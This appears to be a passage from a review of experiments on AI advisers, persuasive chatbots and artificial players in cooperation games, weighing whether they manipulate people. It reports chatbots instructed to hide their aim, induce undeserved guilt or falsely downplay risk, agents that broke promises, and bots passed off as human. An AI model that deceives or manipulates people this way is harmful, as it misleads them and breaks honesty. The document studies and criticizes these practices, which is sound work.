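The facilitators shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though overall agreement hardly changed. Parisi and colleagues had not planned to look for this effect, so it needs confirming. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, mainly because they found them more inclusive, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally. Participants also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators steered the outcome, so their satisfaction does not show that the facilitators were neutral.

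Players who know an agent's aim may still not know how it will bias their decisions. The facilitators' instructions were about how to run a discussion and help people agree, so a designer could have disclosed them completely without warning anyone that some charities would gain. Designers can't disclose a bias they haven't noticed, so someone has to measure it by comparing decisions made with and without the adviser, as Parisi and colleagues did.

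Pat does well on two of the five questions, because it was openly a bot and players could ignore it without penalty. But Pat never told players in its messages that it was there to raise contributions, and they had no say in that aim. Its truthfulness is harder to judge. It told players that their payments affected the risk, which was true of the game as Renoux and colleagues had described it but false of the scripted game the players were in. That deception came from the experiment, and a real adviser wouldn't need it.

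A real adviser, however, would have to choose which facts to mention. Suppose a designer tested Pat's twelve messages and kept only those that seemed to raise contributions. The designer would keep the message with the strongest result, which said that larger contributions make the pest less likely to spread. The designer would first drop the message that a player's payment affects both the risk and the bonus. Yet that message comes closest to describing the whole dilemma, because it mentions what the player gives up as well as what the group gains. Players would get a one-sided picture even if every remaining message were true. Reporting the group's average only in rounds when it is high would have the same effect.

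A designer can reduce this kind of steering by deciding what to show before seeing how it affects contributions. For Anna, that would mean including the row for giving nothing and reporting the others' average every round, even when it has fallen. The adviser could still point out how much more everyone earns at 8 tokens each. Players could also choose which figures to see, which would give them some say in what the adviser does. Such an adviser might well raise contributions less than a selective one.

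## Can a persuasive chatbot raise contributions, and could it lower them?

Advisers that only supply information have had weak effects so far. A chatbot can also argue for a particular contribution and answer a player's objections, which gives it more ways to persuade and to mislead. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested such chatbots in a collective-risk game, with some urging players to give more and others urging them to give less. The chatbots that argued for giving less had the larger effect.

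### A chatbot in a flood game

Møller and colleagues recruited 1,283 people online and put them in groups of up to five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and could give any number of them to prevent a flood. The target was 6 tokens per player, or 30 for a full group. If the group reached it, everyone kept their remaining tokens, worth 5 cents each. If it fell short, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone lost that round's tokens. Groups started afresh each round. Players saw the group's total but not what each person had given, and they couldn't talk to each other.

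Players in the control group just chose a contribution. The others made a first choice, then either read a short message or chatted with a language model for at least 30 seconds, and then made a final choice. The messages came from a fixed set of five, all recommending large contributions. The chatbots could use the player's first choice and earlier contributions. Tailored versions could also use the result of a test of social preferences, in which the player had chosen nine times how to divide money with a stranger. Everyone in a group got the same treatment.

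| Treatment | Targets met out of 5 | Average contribution per round | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 3.75 | 6.30 tokens | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 tokens | $0.70 |
| Cooperative chatbot | 4.29 | 6.62 tokens | $0.72 |
| Cooperative chatbot, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 tokens | $0.71 |
| Selfish chatbot | 2.54 | 5.62 tokens | $0.54 |
| Selfish chatbot, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 tokens | $0.49 |

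Reconsidering a contribution could change it even without persuasion, and the control group had no chance to reconsider. The fixed-message group is the fairer comparison because its members also chose twice. Its results almost matched the control group's, so contributions were higher with the cooperative chatbots whichever group is used for comparison.

It is less certain that their arguments made the difference, because no group talked with a chatbot that had no aim, and discussing the game for half a minute might raise contributions by itself. The closest evidence suggests that talk alone does little. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, which had no instructions to raise or lower donations. They gave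 £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after a chat with another person and £30.40 with no chat, and these differences could be due to chance. However, donating to charity isn't a social dilemma, and the group with no chat, unlike the others, didn't make a first choice that they could then revise.

The cooperative chatbots clearly affected contributions only in the first round. Møller and colleagues call the effect short-lived, but their averages suggest that some of it lasted. Groups with the untailored chatbot met 0.54 more targets on average. If the chatbot had helped only in round one, it would have had to raise that round's success rate by 54 percentage points to produce this gain. A smaller benefit in several rounds is at least as plausible, and about 50 groups per treatment are too few to detect one reliably.

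In later rounds, the cooperative chatbots still raised players' final choices above their first choices. If contributions ended up close to the control group's, players' first choices must have been lower, perhaps because some had begun to treat them as opening offers. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that a chatbot can raise contributions than that it can stabilize them.

### Why did the selfish chatbots have more effect?

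The selfish chatbots typically suggested cutting a contribution by 2 or 3 tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested adding 1. Contributions fell by 0.7 and 0.9 tokens with the selfish chatbots and rose by about 0.3 with the cooperative ones, so the change per token suggested was roughly the same in both directions.

The selfish chatbots also had more room to change the outcome. Control groups met 3.75 of their five targets, so a cooperative chatbot could add at most 1.25, while a selfish one could remove up to 3.75. The two cooperative chatbots reduced the number of missed targets by 43 and 36 percent, and the two selfish ones reduced the number of met targets by 32 and 46 percent. By this measure, persuading people to be selfish wasn't clearly easier than persuading them to cooperate.

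The selfish effect probably remained significant in all five rounds partly because a larger effect is easier to detect. Another reason may be how groups learn in this game. A group that overshoots the target can see that it has tokens to spare, so extra giving in one round can encourage cuts in the next. One player whose group had reached 31 reasoned that cutting from 8 tokens to 7 would still leave it at 30. Control groups that fell short could also see by how much and make up the difference, which would shrink the cooperative chatbots' lead. With a selfish chatbot, a shortfall should also have prompted people to give more, but the chatbot argued against it every time.

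Selfish advice may also give people an excuse to act selfishly. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting a higher number. People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, and those who read AI-written advice to lie reported 4.59. Advice to be honest left the average at 4.00, still above the 3.5 that honest reports would average. People who read advice to lie also found lying more justifiable than those who read advice to be honest.

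People partly excuse selfish behavior when someone advised it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let 633 people pay to punish someone who had kept all their money instead of sharing it with a climate charity. Participants spent an average of 5.4 points on punishment when the person had received no advice, 4.3 when the advice had been to act selfishly and 6.1 when it had been to share. Whether the advice came from a person or a language model made no difference.

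These results don't show that people are generally more open to bad advice than to good. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 11.9 points when GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. Money may explain why the die experiment came out differently, since people could earn more by lying about a die but not by believing a conspiracy theory. People can often earn more by contributing less to a common pot too, so an argument for contributing less gives them a reason to do what they are already tempted to do.

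A chatbot might lower contributions without anyone intending it. When Maier and colleagues asked their model directly what to do with the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers, and it endorsed what the user was doing in 87 percent of chats. It could encourage a player leaning toward free-riding in the same way. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people became less willing to repair a conflict after consulting a flattering chatbot, which was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. But Maier and colleagues found no significant drop in donations, so this effect on contributions is still only suspected.

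### Whose interest did the advice serve?

The cooperative chatbots didn't leave players worse off on average. Bonuses averaged $0.72 with the untailored chatbot, compared with $0.68 in the control group and $0.70 in the fixed-message group. The difference is at most four cents for five conversations, and Møller and colleagues didn't test whether it could be due to chance.

Players could have earned much more, $1.00 each, if everyone had given exactly 6 tokens every round. The control group's average of 6.30 would have met every target if the tokens had been evenly spread. Groups lost money mainly because they coordinated poorly, falling short in some rounds and overshooting in others, and tokens above the target earned nothing. An adviser designed to raise their earnings would have recommended 6 to everyone, including players who were planning to give 8.

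The cooperative chatbots instead had instructions to get the player to contribute more, whatever the player had pledged. The instructions included the fair share of 6 as background. The fixed messages also favored higher contributions, and one recommended contributing more than the minimum.

For someone already giving a fair share, this was probably bad financial advice. Suppose Anna gives 6 tokens in a group that meets its target in three rounds out of four, as the average control group did. If she gives one more token each round, she loses that token in the three successful rounds. Suppose the group would have been exactly one token short in the fourth, so her extra token meets the target. She then keeps 3 tokens for certain instead of having a one-in-five chance of keeping 4, an expected gain of 2.2 tokens. Over the four rounds, she is still 0.8 tokens worse off. The other four players,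 who have 17 tokens left between them in the fourth round, gain an expected 13.6 in total.

These assumptions favor the chatbot, because real groups often miss by more than one token. If Anna had been giving only 4, the same advice would have left her slightly ahead. So following the advice could benefit people who were giving little, but for people already doing their share it meant a sacrifice that mostly helped others. It may be reasonable for the chatbot to ask for that sacrifice, provided it tells them that others would get most of the benefit.

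The selfish chatbots were instructed to maximize the player's own earnings, and they also failed at that. One player can earn more by contributing less when the group has tokens to spare. But when all five players got the same advice from the tailored version, groups missed more than half of their targets, and players earned $0.49 on average, compared with the $0.50 they would have earned if nobody had ever contributed.

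### The instructions behind the conversations

Møller and colleagues published the chatbots' instructions, so we can apply the five questions about manipulation to them. Players seem to have known they were talking to a machine, since the exit survey asked how "the AI" had influenced them.

Players had less chance of knowing the chatbot's aim. Møller and colleagues instructed the cooperative chatbot to influence the player "subtly" and to avoid saying outright that the player could still change their choice. The published materials include no notice telling players what the chatbot was trying to achieve. The researchers also told players that the test of social preferences was "not part of the main experiment", although its results determined how the tailored chatbots would argue.

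The tailored chatbots do worst on giving people true reasons they can weigh. The chatbot was instructed to appeal to moral duty and create "subtle guilt about disappointing the team" in players whom the test classed as cooperative. The instructions didn't make this depend on whether the player had given less than the others, and the game didn't show what each person gave. On Noggle's account, making people feel undeserved guilt is a clear sign of manipulation.

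The chatbot was supposed to present higher contributions to players classed as individualistic as a "smart self-preservation strategy". That was probably false for a player in Anna's position. Yet individualistic players were the ones who contributed significantly more across the whole game with the tailored cooperative chatbot than in the control group.

The selfish chatbots had more plainly deceptive instructions, which were to play down the risk of a flood and to tell cooperative players that others were taking advantage of them, whatever the others had done.

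Both types of chatbot pass the test of whether people could easily refuse. Players made the final choice themselves and faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. Many argued back, especially when the chatbot urged them to give more. But players had no say in the chatbot's aim, and Møller and colleagues could give the same model either aim by changing its instructions.

The guilt and the tailoring don't appear to have helped the cooperative chatbots. The untailored version had no instructions to use guilt and met slightly more targets, 4.29 compared with 4.20. Google DeepMind's experiments on policy and finance gave a similar result. But the untailored chatbot still hid its aim, so its success doesn't show that a chatbot that disclosed its aim would do as well.

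An open version would be easy to write. It could tell every player that its goal is for the group to reach 30 tokens, that 6 each is enough, that anything above the target is lost, and that everyone is getting the same advice. This would also help players coordinate in a way that private encouragement to give more can't.

### Would an honest chatbot persuade as well?

Tailoring also adds little in much larger experiments on political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 percentage points across conditions. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points.

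*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals tailored to the reader's demographic group raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both studies. Tailoring may have made Møller and colleagues' selfish chatbot more effective, but they compared each chatbot with the control group and didn't compare the tailored and untailored selfish versions with each other.

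Facts changed opinions more than tailoring did. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

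The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model that produces as many facts as it can runs short of true ones.

But a contribution is an action, and what changes opinions may not change behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments with 14,779 people. The versions that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Of eight strategies, presenting facts about the issue was the best or nearly the best at changing opinions but the worst at winning signatures, adding 16.2 points. A mixture that could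 also draw on emotion, anticipated regret and requests for small commitments added 23.7. A designer could therefore rule out emotional pressure and still keep about two-thirds of the effect by relying on facts.

Facts about what one person's action achieves may work better than facts about the issue. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used concrete information about what donations accomplish to raise money for Save the Children. People could give any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to Claude gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, while professional fundraisers raised giving by 7 pence. So a chatbot can persuade people to give up money by offering reasons they can weigh. In the flood game, the equivalent would be to tell Anna that the last total was 28 and that two more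 tokens would have saved everyone's earnings.

About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation decision, so one good conversation is unlikely to create a lasting habit of giving.

People also don't reliably notice when a persuader gets its facts wrong. In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people thought it had made things up, so whoever builds the chatbot is responsible for its accuracy.

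When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its conversations in favor of conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. Its conversations against them remained about as effective. A persuader may therefore lose little persuasiveness by sticking to the truth, at least when the facts support its position.

The same rule would do less to restrain a selfish chatbot in a social dilemma. There is little true evidence for a false conspiracy theory, but a chatbot can argue for free-riding in a public goods game by showing Anna her true payoffs.

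## Do people follow the example of a cooperative artificial player?

An artificial player can set an example by giving, whereas a chatbot has to persuade people to give. So far, experiments offer little support for the idea that people contribute more when an artificial player contributes everything in every round. In theory, its example should raise the contributions of conditional cooperators, and unlike a human leader, it won't stop when the others fail to follow. An artificial player seems to increase cooperation more when it cooperates only with people who cooperate, although the evidence for that comes mainly from simulations and two-player games.

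### How far can one giver move a group?

Suppose Anna plays with a bot and two people who give 5 tokens each. If the bot also gives 5, the others' average is 5, and under Fischbacher and Gächter's rule Anna gives 3.1. If the bot gives all 20 of its tokens, the average is 10 and Anna gives 5.2. When the bot gives 15 more tokens, Anna gives only about two more, because the average rises by just 5 and she matches less than half of that increase.

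The effect grows a little as people respond to one another. If Anna and the other two all follow the rule, they settle at giving 1.3 tokens each when the bot gives nothing, and 5.3 when the fourth player gives everything, as the human leader did in the earlier example. The difference is a fifth of what each player has to spend, so a reasonably large experiment should detect it.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, ran an experiment with 236 people. Each group of three people and one bot played ten rounds. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and could put any of them in a shared pot. The pot grew by half and was then split equally among the four players, so each token given returned 0.375 tokens to the giver. Some bots always gave all 100 tokens, some matched the group's average from the previous round, and some gave nothing.

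The bot's strategy made no significant difference to contributions, which started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40 whichever bot was in the group. Groups with the always-giving bot tended to contribute a few tokens more than the others, but groups with the free-riding bot contributed slightly more than groups with the matching bot, which is hard to explain if people were following the bot's example.

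The generous bot did make people better off. Each person received 37.5 tokens a round from its 100-token contribution, and would have received nothing from a free-riding bot. But this was a subsidy, and it would end as soon as the bot's funder withdrew it.

### What the experiment can rule out

Participants saw only the group's total. If the other three players gave 180 tokens between them, a participant couldn't tell whether a bot had given 100 and two people 40 each, or whether all three had given 60 each. Participants could respond to a higher total, but they couldn't see one player giving everything round after round, which is what we normally mean by setting an example. Mutzner and colleagues accept that people might react differently to a bot whose contributions they could see.

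The experiment was also small. Each combination of bot strategy and label (half the participants were told that the bot was human) had about 40 people. They played in groups of three and influenced each other, so each combination had only about 13 independent groups. If participants had followed Fischbacher and Gächter's rule, those with the always-giving bot would have ended up giving about 20 tokens more than those with the free-riding bot, and the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference that large. But participants responded to each other less strongly than the rule assumes. A rough calculation from the responses that Mutzner and colleagues measured gives an expected difference of only about 7 tokens, which the experiment could easily have missed.

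The main statistical model makes a small effect even harder to detect because it compares the bots after adjusting for what the rest of the group gave in the previous round. A generous bot would have its effect largely by raising that amount, so the adjustment removes some of the effect being measured. The unadjusted averages don't have this problem, and they differ by only a few tokens. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large effect, but a modest one remains possible.

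The always-giving bot may also have had so little influence because people already considered giving half acceptable, so a player who gave everything didn't make others look stingy. After the game, participants rated how socially acceptable different contributions were on a four-point scale. Giving nothing scored 1.3, giving 50 tokens scored 3.2, and giving all 100 scored only slightly more, about 3.5.

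An older experiment also suggests that generosity doesn't spread easily, even among conditional cooperators. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed 24 people in networks where each played with their neighbors. They expected cooperation to do better in tightly knit networks, where cooperators could reinforce each other, but the shape of the network made no significant difference to average contributions. To test whether this was because people weren't conditional cooperators, the researchers added artificial players that gave everything or nothing. People did generally behave like conditional cooperators, which leaves the researchers' other explanation, that neighbors who cooperate conditionally don't reinforce each other enough to raise cooperation overall.

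### Why unconditional giving doesn't change the incentives

A bot's generosity gives Anna no financial reason to be generous herself. When a bot gives 20 tokens, she receives 8 whether she gives everything or nothing, and each token she gives still costs her 0.6 tokens. A generous bot can get her to give more only through her willingness to match others.

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) used a simulation with no human participants to explore what would happen if that willingness didn't exist. Each of the 1,024 simulated players is defined only by its probability of contributing one unit to a pot shared by five players. Players who earn more leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, and random changes occasionally introduce new probabilities. Over 10,000 generations, the population moves toward the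 probabilities that earn the most.

With no artificial agents, contributing pays only if the experimenter multiplies the pot by at least five, because a contributor gets back a fifth of the multiplied unit. Hintze and Adami then replaced some of each player's partners with agents and tried three policies:

- When the agents always contributed, the simulated players were no more willing to contribute than before. Total contributions rose only because the agents' own were included.
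- When players controlled the agents, they evolved to make the agents contribute while still needing the same fivefold return before they contributed themselves.
- When the agents copied the player, contributing began to pay at much lower returns.

Copying works because a player's decision now moves more than one unit. If one of the four partners is a copying agent, a player who contributes puts two units into the pot, their own and the agent's, but pays for only one. Their share of those two units covers the cost once the pot is multiplied by 2.5. In general, if k is the number of partners and ρ is the fraction of them that copy, contributing pays when:

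multiplier ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

| Copying agents among four partners | Multiplier at which contributing pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.0 |

The formula also helps explain why the matching bot had so little effect in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment. In the simulation, every player has agents that copy only that player, whereas a single bot in a group with three people has to respond to all of them. If it matches their average, each extra token Anna gives eventually leads the bot to give an extra third of a token. Under the experiment's rules, this would raise her return from 0.375 to 0.5 tokens for each token she gave, so she would still lose half of it. She also didn't know the bot's strategy, so she had no reason to expect even that much in return.

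In *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a university news release on the work's publication in *npj Complexity*, Kish (2026) wrote that AI agents "override natural human greed". The simulation doesn't support that. Its players have no greed to override and no feelings about fairness, and the agents copy them perfectly, which a real program could do only if it could observe each person's behavior. The simulation is useful for showing arithmetically that agents can make contributing profitable by copying players, but not by always giving.

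### Choosing whom to help

It is impractical for an agent to copy one person at a time in a large population where people rarely meet the same partner twice. The agent could use reputations instead. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a population of 100 in which one player at a time can accept a loss to give another player a larger benefit. Everyone has a good or bad reputation, which depends on how they treated others. The simulated people gradually copy whichever strategy earns more.

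When the benefit of helping was only twice its cost, most of the simulated people ended up never helping. Replacing four of the 100 with agents that helped only players in good standing raised cooperation considerably under three of the four main social norms Pires and Santos tested. The agents made a good reputation worth having, because people who refused to help others later lost the agents' help. They also gave people a successful strategy to copy. When the researchers prevented the simulated people from copying the agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern.

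In this model, agents that helped everyone left cooperation among the simulated people largely unchanged, because those who never helped could take advantage of the agents. Even a few agents that never helped anyone destroyed whatever cooperation there was.

The results depend on how people judge refusals. Under a norm called shunning, refusing to help someone damages a player's reputation, even if the person refused has a bad one. Artificial agents that help only players with good reputations therefore lose their own good standing. Under this norm, they raised cooperation substantially only when the researchers fixed their reputations as good. Pires and Santos warn that this finding does not justify trusting AI uncritically.

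Cooperation gets harder when people have different information about each other. If Anna refuses to help someone she considers bad, a neighbor who considers that person good will think Anna is behaving badly. In another simulation, Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, found that occasional contact with a single agent following a fixed strategy could reduce such disagreements and raise cooperation. They ran no experiments with people.

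Whether unconditional agents help also depends on the game. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, modeled several two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate), agents that always cooperated had little effect as long as the simulated people reliably copied whichever strategy did better. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates too, even a minority of such agents could lead the whole population to cooperate. In the snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better choice only if the partner defects, agents made the simulated people cooperate less by always cooperating and more by always defecting.

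A collective-risk game can resemble either the stag hunt or the snowdrift game. In Milinski's version, if one of the six players is a bot that is certain to give its full 40 euros, the five people need to raise only 80 euros of the 120-euro target, or 16 each instead of 20. As in a stag hunt, that could help a group succeed when its members don't trust each other to contribute enough. But as in a snowdrift game, it also lets people give less, so a higher success rate wouldn't show that anyone had followed the bot's example.

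### Playing with one agent at a time

In experiments with two players, participants don't have to spot one giver in a group's total. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect and then sees what the other did. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of this game, with a new partner each round. Before each choice, each player sent their partner two messages. Some students played with each other, and the others played with agents based on the language model GPT-4.

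The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued only their own payoff. Cooperative agents tried to maximize what both players earned together. Fair agents tried to balance their own interest against the common interest, leaning slightly toward their own. The researchers did not directly tell the agents when to cooperate.

Among students who knew what they were playing with, only fair agents drew about as much cooperation as human partners. Students cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents than with humans, by about half a standard deviation, even though those agents almost always cooperated. The gap was about twice as large with selfish agents. Students playing with fair agents also expected more cooperation from other students than any other group did. Among those playing with cooperative agents, some expected other students to return the kindness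 and some expected them to exploit it.

The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, while the selfish ones often broke their promises and the cooperative ones never did. When Wang and colleagues combined the results for all three personas, human cooperation was highest where agents occasionally broke their promises. This may reflect other differences between the personas, including what they wrote, rather than an effect of the broken promises. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, but suggest that people respond well to a partner who is willing to cooperate but will stop if others don't.

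Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested something closer to ordinary reciprocity, because the players stayed together. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2, and knew when their partner was an AI. After each round, there was an 80 percent chance that the game would continue. The payoffs in points were:

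| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| You defect | 37 | 17 |

With these payoffs, whether defecting is worthwhile depends on how the partner responds. Defecting earns 7 extra points every round against a partner who always cooperates, but only once against a partner who stops cooperating after a defection. If both players then defect until the game ends, each earns 17 points a round instead of 30. The game lasts four more rounds on average, so the defector can expect to lose 52 points after gaining 7.

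GPT-5.2 behaved like the second kind of partner. It cooperated in the first round of at least about nine games out of ten, and it rarely defected first. Yet without any conversation, people cooperated in only 49 percent of rounds, and about 40 percent of them played as if they had decided always to defect. Cooperation broke down in 64 percent of these games, and the person was almost always the first to defect. Many people didn't follow the cooperative example even though it was clearly visible, it came from their only partner, and money was at stake.

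People cooperated much more when they had one conversation with the AI before each game. They cooperated in 84 percent of rounds, and letting them chat before every round raised this only to 85 percent. The AI usually proposed cooperation and said what it would do if the person defected, and it mostly did what it had said. People could therefore learn from the conversation what they would otherwise have had to learn by defecting and suffering the consequences. They also learned some of this through experience. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three games to 52 percent in the last three.

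Anwar and Georgalos ran the AI sessions without chat in Birmingham and the other AI sessions in Lancaster, so some of the difference could come from the participants. The two groups of students were similar, though, and a gap of 35 percentage points is probably too large for differences between them to explain. No group talked with the AI about something irrelevant, or read its rule without being able to reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated rule from that of the promises people made in return.

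People playing with another person, with chat before every round, cooperated in 76 percent of rounds, compared with 85 percent for people playing with the AI. The difference could be due to chance, and it had almost disappeared by the last three games.

### Why reciprocity is harder in a group

With one partner, an agent can stop cooperating and affect only the person who defected. In a public goods game, doing so affects everyone because the group shares the pot. If a bot in Anna's group responds to one free-rider by cutting its contribution from 20 tokens to zero, each of the three people loses 8 tokens, including those who gave generously. The bot then looks like another free-rider to conditional cooperators, who may give less in turn.

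A reciprocating bot can therefore speed up the decline it was supposed to prevent. A more forgiving bot might avoid this by reducing its contributions only slightly, or by waiting several rounds before reducing them, but then free-riders lose less. The two-player results are good evidence that people cooperate with an agent that responds to them. They are much weaker evidence of what one such agent could do among many people who can't tell whom it is responding to.

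Agents can avoid this problem by acting on individual relationships rather than on the shared pool. Shirado and Christakis (2020) found in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* that bots increased cooperation more by changing who played with whom than by using the other strategies tested.

### Is setting an example honest?

Giving money is hard to call manipulation when everyone knows who is giving it and why, but the five questions show how easily that can change with these artificial players.

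A bot that passes as a person fails the first question even if it never sends a message. A program has nothing of its own to lose, so Anna can't learn from its 20 tokens what people are willing to do. If she believes it is human, she may keep giving because she wrongly thinks another person made a sacrifice.

Mutzner and colleagues misled 114 of their 236 participants in this way. Their results suggest that a designer would gain little from doing the same. Contributions differed by less than half a token out of 100 between people who thought the bot was human and people who knew it was artificial. A formal test, which the researchers had not planned in advance, ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. Wang and colleagues' main results also held when they told students only that a partner might be a machine or a human. In some other experiments, people do cooperate less with partners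 they believe are machines. That gives designers more reason to be tempted by deception, but it would still be dishonest.

Labeling the bot may not be enough if its contributions are mixed in with everyone else's. In the earlier example, Anna's screen would show an average of 10 tokens when the other two people had given only 5 each. An honest display would report people's contributions separately from the bot's. It would also remove much of the bot's influence on conditional cooperators, unless they chose to follow a program's example.

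Telling people that a bot will give 20 tokens whatever happens lets free-riders know they can safely exploit it, but telling them that an agent will cooperate for as long as its partner does gives them a reason to cooperate. A reciprocating agent can hardly influence a newcomer's first choice unless the newcomer knows or guesses its rule, so a designer who relies on reciprocity has an incentive to explain how the agent works.

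The fair agents sometimes broke their promises to cooperate, which is deception even if it was rare and people cooperated more with them overall. GPT-5.2 usually kept to the rule it had stated, and its partners still cooperated in 84 percent of rounds. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare their results directly, but the GPT-5.2 result is a reason to doubt that an agent needs to break its word to sustain cooperation.

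People lose nothing by refusing to cooperate with an unconditional giver, but if they refuse to cooperate with a reciprocating agent, they lose its cooperation. This seems fair as long as they know the rule, because the agent is only withholding help it was never obliged to give. The pressure to cooperate grows with the number of agents. If all of Anna's partners were programs that copied her, she could never benefit from anyone else's contribution without making her own. People also lose more from a mistake when the agent is unforgiving. In the games without chat, once GPT-5.2 had started to punish, it usually kept defecting until the end.

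None of the participants had a say in what the agents were for. Hintze and Adami raise concerns about manipulation and consent but suggest that people might easily accept agents that promote cooperation because it is "in the interest of all". This leaves open who decides what counts as cooperating. An agent that helps only people in good standing needs a definition of good standing, and Pires and Santos warn about letting autonomous systems dictate what is acceptable. The players could choose the rule themselves before the game, which would also ensure that everyone knew it.

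## Can an artificial planner raise cooperation by changing who interacts with whom?

A planner that changes the links between people can act against a free-rider without hurting the whole group, because cutting a link directly affects only the two people it joins. In two sets of experiments played for real money, programs that suggested which links to make or break raised cooperation above its starting level, when it would usually have declined.

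### The network cooperation game

Both research teams used the same game. Each of 16 players is linked to some of the others, called neighbors. In each round, a player either cooperates with all of their neighbors or defects with all of them. Cooperating costs 5 cents per neighbor and gives each neighbor 10 cents. A player's earnings for the round are:

if cooperating: $0.10 × cooperating neighbors − $0.05 × all neighbors

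if defecting: $0.10 × cooperating neighbors

Suppose Anna starts with five neighbors:

| Anna's neighbors | She earns if she cooperates | She earns if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Five cooperators | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Two cooperators and three defectors | −$0.05 | $0.20 |
| Two cooperators, after she drops the defectors | $0.10 | $0.20 |

In any single round, Anna earns 5 cents more per neighbor by defecting than by cooperating. Cooperating makes her money only when more than half of her neighbors cooperate, and she breaks even at half. Dropping the three defectors turns her 5-cent loss from cooperating into a 10-cent gain. Defecting would then earn her 10 cents more than cooperating, down from 25.

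If the links are fixed, Anna can stop paying for defectors only by defecting herself, which also hurts her neighbors who cooperate. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) found that people keep cooperating on a fixed network as long as the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of neighbors. Here the ratio is only 2, so players with four or five neighbors should gradually stop cooperating.

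### Bots that suggest whom to drop

Shirado and Christakis ran this game for 30 rounds with 1,024 people in 64 networks. In every round, the game picked 5 percent of all pairs at random and let one member of each pair make or break the link between them, after seeing whether the other person had just cooperated. In most groups, each person also had one bot as a neighbor. Some of the bots offered their neighbor an extra chance to change a link, which raised the share of pairs with such a chance to 16 percent. The bots had information only about the nearby part of the network, and people could ignore their offers.

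| What the bots offered | Cooperating in round 1 | Cooperating in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A link to make or break, chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that offered no changes and simply cooperated, or copied their neighbor's last choice, did little to slow the decline.

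The random offers kept cooperation steady without steering anyone toward or away from defectors, just by giving players about three times as many chances to choose their partners. This would be the easiest method to defend if it worked reliably, but random suggestions did less well in the second set of experiments.

Cooperation collapsed when bots offered people links to cooperators, although this sounds kinder than offering to cut off defectors. The bots made the offer to defectors too, which helped them connect to cooperators. Those cooperators then had to pay for more neighbors who gave nothing back. Only the bots that helped people drop defectors produced clusters of cooperators, and cooperators came to earn more than defectors only in those groups.

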